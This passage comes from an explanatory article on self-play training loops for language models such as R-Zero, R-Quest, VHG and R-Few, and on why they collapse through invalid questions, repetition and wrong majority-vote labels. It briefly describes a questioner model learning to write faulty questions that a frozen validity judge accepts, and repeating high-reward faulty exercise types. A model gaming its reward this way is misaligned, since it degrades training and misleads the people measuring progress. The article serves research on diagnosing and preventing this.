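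They attribute the fall in accuracy to harder questions. The solver from round 1 matched GPT-4o on 59% of the first-round questions but only 47% of the third-round ones. However, this test treats GPT-4o's answer to every question as correct, so a mismatch counts as the solver's mistake even when the question is invalid. More invalid questions would therefore lower the score just as harder ones would.

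The labels got worse before any scores fell. In R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 42.58 to 48.06 in the first round, reached 49.07 by the third, and fell to 46.52 in the fourth. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's score peaked after one round. In VisPlay, the 3-billion-parameter model's average score rose throughout the three rounds, but more than half of the first-round gain came from one yes-or-no test, where the score rose from 33% to 92%. The starting score was well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model may mainly have learned to answer in the right format.

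### Counting invalid questions

Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for longer. They drew 200 random questions from the pool in each of the first five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether each was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in round 1 (95% interval 70% to 82%) to 39.5% in round 5 (33% to 46%).

The agreement filter, which in this run kept agreement between 0.3 and 0.8, made matters worse. Among the fifth-round questions that passed it, only 27.64% were valid. In terms of odds, there were 60.5/39.5, or 1.53, invalid questions for each valid one before the filter, and 72.36/27.64, or 2.62, after it. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

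2.62 / 1.53 = 1.7

so an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. (This is the ratio *b*/*g* from the section on filtering, which has to be below 1 for a filter to help.) The percentages fit a sample in which 89 of 121 invalid questions passed and 34 of 79 valid ones did. With those counts, the 95% interval for the ratio is 1.3 to 2.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

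Li and colleagues also labelled a larger sample of questions that had passed the filter, drawn equally from the five rounds after removing duplicates. At least 57% of these 2,300 questions were invalid:

| Error type | Questions | Share of invalid questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that contradict each other | 380 | 29% |
| Without a solution | 362 | 27% |
| More than one reading | 315 | 24% |
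| Too little information | 181 | 14% |
| Malformed | 72 | 5% |
| Anything else | 7 | 1% |
| Total | 1,317 | 100% |

Nobody balanced these types, so the table gives a better idea of what a loop produces than the counts in MathDebugger or ValiMath do. Contradictions and questions without a solution make up 56% of the total, and simple rules about wording will miss most of them.

All the validity figures come from GPT-5.6-Sol. According to the appendix, people reviewed only the questions that the model flagged while checking reference answers. Li and colleagues report no human check of the 200-question samples or the error types.

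The fall in validity is still probably real. If the judge's error rates stayed constant, the true fall was at least 37 points, because under the correction formula for judges, a change in the pass rate equals the true change multiplied by *J*, which is at most 1. But the judge might have become stricter as the questions grew stranger. Checking 50 questions by hand in rounds 1 and 5 would have helped rule that out.

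### Repairing the questions

To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions had the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version. GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second version, trying to keep their subject and difficulty.

Scores with the original and repaired questions were similar early in training and then diverged. The final average over seven mathematics tests was 46.54 with the original questions and 49.91 with the repaired ones. The model had scored 46.17 before training, so training on the original questions barely improved its score, even though 60% of them were valid.

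This is the best evidence that invalid questions contribute to the decline. It doesn't show whether they do harm themselves or just take the place of valid ones, because no run used the 766 valid questions alone. The repair may also have improved the labels, because a repaired question can have a correct label.

### R-Quest: teaching the solver to reject questions

Li and colleagues propose a remedy, R-Quest, in which the solver learns to recognise invalid questions before the loop begins. It trains on 1,943 of the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled, and should answer "INVALID" when a question is faulty. The solver earns 1 point for a right answer or a justified rejection and loses half a point for rejecting a valid question, the same penalty Peng and colleagues used.

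In each round, the solver first gives nine replies about whether a question is valid. If most of them reject the question, the questioner gets a negative reward of ½ − *u*, where *u* is the share of replies that reject it. The ambiguous question about Tom and his father would get −0.28 if seven of the nine replies rejected it.

A question that passes this validity gate then goes through a novelty gate. A frozen copy of the base model compares it with eight random questions from the same batch, and a single match cancels the reward. If a share *q* of the batch is the same kind of exercise as the question, its chance of passing is roughly (1 − *q*)⁸, which is 43% when *q* is 10% and 6% when *q* is 30%.

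Only a question that passes both gates gets a reward for difficulty. The solver answers it ten more times, and the reward is the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*, where *s* is the agreement among those answers. R-Quest keeps R-Zero's agreement filter and majority labels for the solver's training questions, but the questions must also pass the validity vote. One-tenth of each training set comes from the original labelled questions, so that the solver keeps its ability to reject questions.

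The table shows scores for Qwen3-4B-Base with and without each part. The first three columns give the best of five rounds.

| Version | Mathematics | Code | General reasoning | Mathematics after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.17 | 58.79 | 28.79 | No training |
| R-Zero, with neither gate | 49.10 | 59.27 | 31.21 | 34.60 |
| Novelty gate only | 50.27 | 61.28 | 31.53 | Late collapse |
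| Validity gate only | 51.02 | 61.98 | 31.80 | Mild decline, still above base |
| Both gates, validity judge frozen | 49.93 | 61.85 | 32.39 | Not reported |
| R-Quest | 51.64 | 62.69 | 32.75 | 51.92 |

After ten rounds, R-Quest was 17.32 points ahead of R-Zero, which had fallen far below the base model. Much of that gap comes from running R-Zero past its peak in round 3, when it scored 49.10, only 2.8 points below R-Quest's best. R-Quest's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on stopping at the right time, since it scored above R-Zero's peak in every round.

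On a second base model, OctoThinker-3B, the best scores over five rounds were 30.69 for R-Quest and 28.25 for R-Zero, up from 24.90. The ten-round experiment covers only Qwen3-4B-Base.

The validity judge has to keep learning. With a frozen judge, the mathematics score was no better than with the novelty gate alone, plausibly because the questioner gradually comes to produce kinds of invalid question that the judge accepts. In R-Quest itself, the solver's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on valid and on invalid questions) rose from 64.8% before the loop to 72.9% in round 10.

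By then the judge was strict. On 297 questions kept out of training, it rejected 86% of the invalid ones, which implies that it accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. Strict filtering makes sense when new questions are easy to write, but it may remove some of the hardest ones.

GPT-5.6-Sol judged between 94.5% and 97.5% of R-Quest's questions valid from round 4 onwards. That figure needs some caution because the same model had labelled the questions used to train the solver to reject invalid ones, and the solver's verdicts were then used to train the questioner. A kind of fault that GPT-5.6-Sol overlooks could therefore become common without lowering the measured rate. The benchmark scores don't have this problem because they use separate reference answers.

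### Is repetition the real cause?

R-Zero's questions also became very repetitive. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol to group 200 training questions from each round by type of exercise. The five largest groups contained 17% of the questions in round 1 and 69% in round 5. With R-Quest, the share in round 5 was 24%.

R-Zero's penalty for similar questions failed to prevent this because it compares wording. It clusters questions using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, and each question's penalty is its cluster's share of the batch. In round 5, the most common kind of exercise was scattered over 22 clusters. If a kind of exercise fills 44% of a batch, each question's penalty would be 0.44 in a single cluster, but only 0.02 if the questions were split equally among 22.

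So repetition, rather than invalidity, could explain the decline. The best test of this is the table with the two gates, where the novelty gate alone raised the best mathematics score by 1.2 points over R-Zero, the validity gate alone by 1.9, and both together by 2.5. Two other methods that mainly target repetition, OCNR and R-Diverse, gained 0.5 and 0.7 points when Li and colleagues rebuilt and tested them. All of these gains are small enough for differences between training runs to matter.

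In the longer runs, which are more informative, the model still collapsed in the later rounds with only the novelty gate, but declined mildly and stayed above the base model with only the validity gate. Invalid questions therefore seem to contribute more to the collapse, though repetition also does some damage. The two problems may be connected, since a questioner will tend to repeat a faulty kind of exercise that earns a high reward.

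A stricter novelty check doesn't always help the solver. When Li and colleagues compared each question with 16 others instead of 8, the questions became more varied but the solver did worse in every round. The stricter check may have removed harder versions of familiar exercises, which are useful for practice.

Huang and colleagues favour the broader explanation that a model loses diversity and amplifies its biases when it trains only on its own output. They doubt that wrong labels are the main cause because models of different sizes started to decline at very different levels of label accuracy. The 0.6-billion-parameter model got worse after a round with 70.6% of the labels correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%.

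That rules out a single threshold for all models, but a larger model may tolerate more wrong labels. R-Quest's results are also evidence against the broader explanation, at least over ten rounds, because its solver trained mostly on questions and labels from the loop and did not collapse.

In round 10, 49.0% of R-Zero's questions were valid, a slightly higher share than in round 5, but the majority answer was right for only 2.06% of the valid questions with a verified answer. For R-Quest, the figure was 54.69%. Filtering out R-Zero's invalid questions at that point would have left a set in which nearly every label was wrong, so the checks have to start in the first rounds.

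### Paying only for verified difficulty

Lai and colleagues, whose method for building integrals appeared earlier, change the questioner's reward. In their loop, VHG, the questioner writes a question *x* together with an answer *y*, and a separate verifier accepts or rejects the pair. The reward is

*R* = *V*(*x*, *y*) × (1 − *Acc*(*x*, *y*))

where *V* is 1 if the verifier accepts the pair and 0 if it doesn't, and *Acc* is the share of the solver's attempts that match *y*. An accepted question that the solver gets right in two of ten attempts earns 0.8. A rejected one earns nothing, however badly the solver does.

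Since the answer doesn't come from a vote, the questioner can also earn the full reward for a valid question that the solver never gets right. In R-Zero, such a question would either get a wrong label or fail the filter. In the third round on integrals, such questions made up 8.7% of all the pairs that VHG's questioner wrote.

For integrals, the verifier applies a hard check by differentiating the answer. In the first round, the questioner learned to write valid pairs before it learned to write difficult ones. Over the first 50 training steps, the valid share more than doubled to 65.2%, while the solver's success rate on valid questions rose slightly from 36.2% to 42.0%. By step 200, the solver's success rate had fallen to 17.6%, and the valid share had risen further. This order makes sense because the questioner gets no reward for difficulty unless the verifier accepts the pair.

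For general mathematics, the verifier is a language model. DeepSeek V3.2 judged the pairs while the questioner trained, and GPT-5.4 then checked the questions for the solver. The table gives the share of single attempts that were correct. Plain GRPO is a baseline without the loop, and the R-Zero column shows R-Zero's best round overall.

| Test | Base model | Plain GRPO | R-Zero | VHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
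| Integrals, competition | 28.8% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 51.0% |
| Integrals, qualifying round | 52.5% | 66.5% | 62.8% | 74.6% |
| Integrals, stress test | 43.3% | 60.2% | 52.9% | 67.8% |
| General mathematics, overall | 56.8% | 67.6% | 66.2% | 69.0% |

VHG beat plain GRPO by about 8 to 12 points on integrals, where it used the hard check, but by only 1.4 points on general mathematics, where a model was the verifier. A less reliable verifier may be part of the reason, but VHG also ran for three rounds on integrals and only one on general mathematics. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a model can accept subtle errors or questions with missing information, and they claim exact validity only for integrals. R-Zero, which has no verifier, did worse than plain GRPO on all four tests, so a loop without one may not be worth running when ordinary training problems are available.

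### Anchoring the loop in human examples

Another remedy is to put a few human examples into every round. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called R-Few. It samples 1% or 5% of the 232,000 web questions in WebInstruct (about 2,300 or 11,600 questions). The questioner generates each new question with zero to five of these as demonstrations. The solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions of medium difficulty, with extra weight on the human ones.

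On nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 49.9 before training, 53.7 after training with R-Zero, 55.1 with R-Few using 1% of the human questions, and 56.7 with R-Few using 5%. General-Reasoner, a model trained on the full WebInstruct set, scored 56.0. For the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Few with 5% scored 50.7, R-Zero 48.2 and General-Reasoner 54.3.

R-Few still labels its own questions by majority vote and doesn't check whether they are valid. Yu and colleagues didn't measure how many were valid, so the gain could come from better questions, from more varied ones, or from training on thousands of human examples. A run on the 5% sample alone would have helped separate these explanations.

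R-Zero's questions became much longer during training, while R-Few's stayed about the same length. The variety of R-Zero's questions, measured by distinct pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then rose as the questions grew longer. Longer texts contain more distinct word pairs, so the later rise was probably not a real gain in variety.

Human data can also come after the loop. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on labelled problems, and it scored 48.99. Two rounds of R-Zero before the same training raised the score to 51.34, but three rounds raised it only to 49.62. The 8-billion-parameter model was still improving after three rounds. For a small model, a short loop followed by trusted data may be the safer choice.

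### What to log each round

The solver's own reward says little about whether the loop is working. The filter selects questions with medium agreement in every round, so the solver begins each round with a middling score even if most of the labels are wrong. Four other measurements are more useful:

- **Validity.** Draw the same number of random questions each round, both before and after the filter, and use the same judge and instructions throughout. With 200 questions, the 95% interval is about 6 or 7 points either way, which is enough to notice a fall like R-Zero's but not a change of 3 points. Someone should also check about 50 of them by hand, because both the questions and the judge's errors may change.
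- **Pseudo-label accuracy on valid questions.** Leave out the invalid ones and compare the rest with answers from a stronger model or a person. Otherwise, a rise in invalid questions will look like a drop in the solver's accuracy.
- **Repetition.** Group a sample by the kind of exercise and record the share in the five largest groups. Average question length is worth recording too, since it can distort measures based on wording.
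- **A benchmark outside the loop.** Test the solver on fixed questions with trusted answers, and save the model after every round. Use one benchmark to decide when to stop and another to report the result, because choosing the best of ten rounds on a test makes the score on that test look slightly too good.
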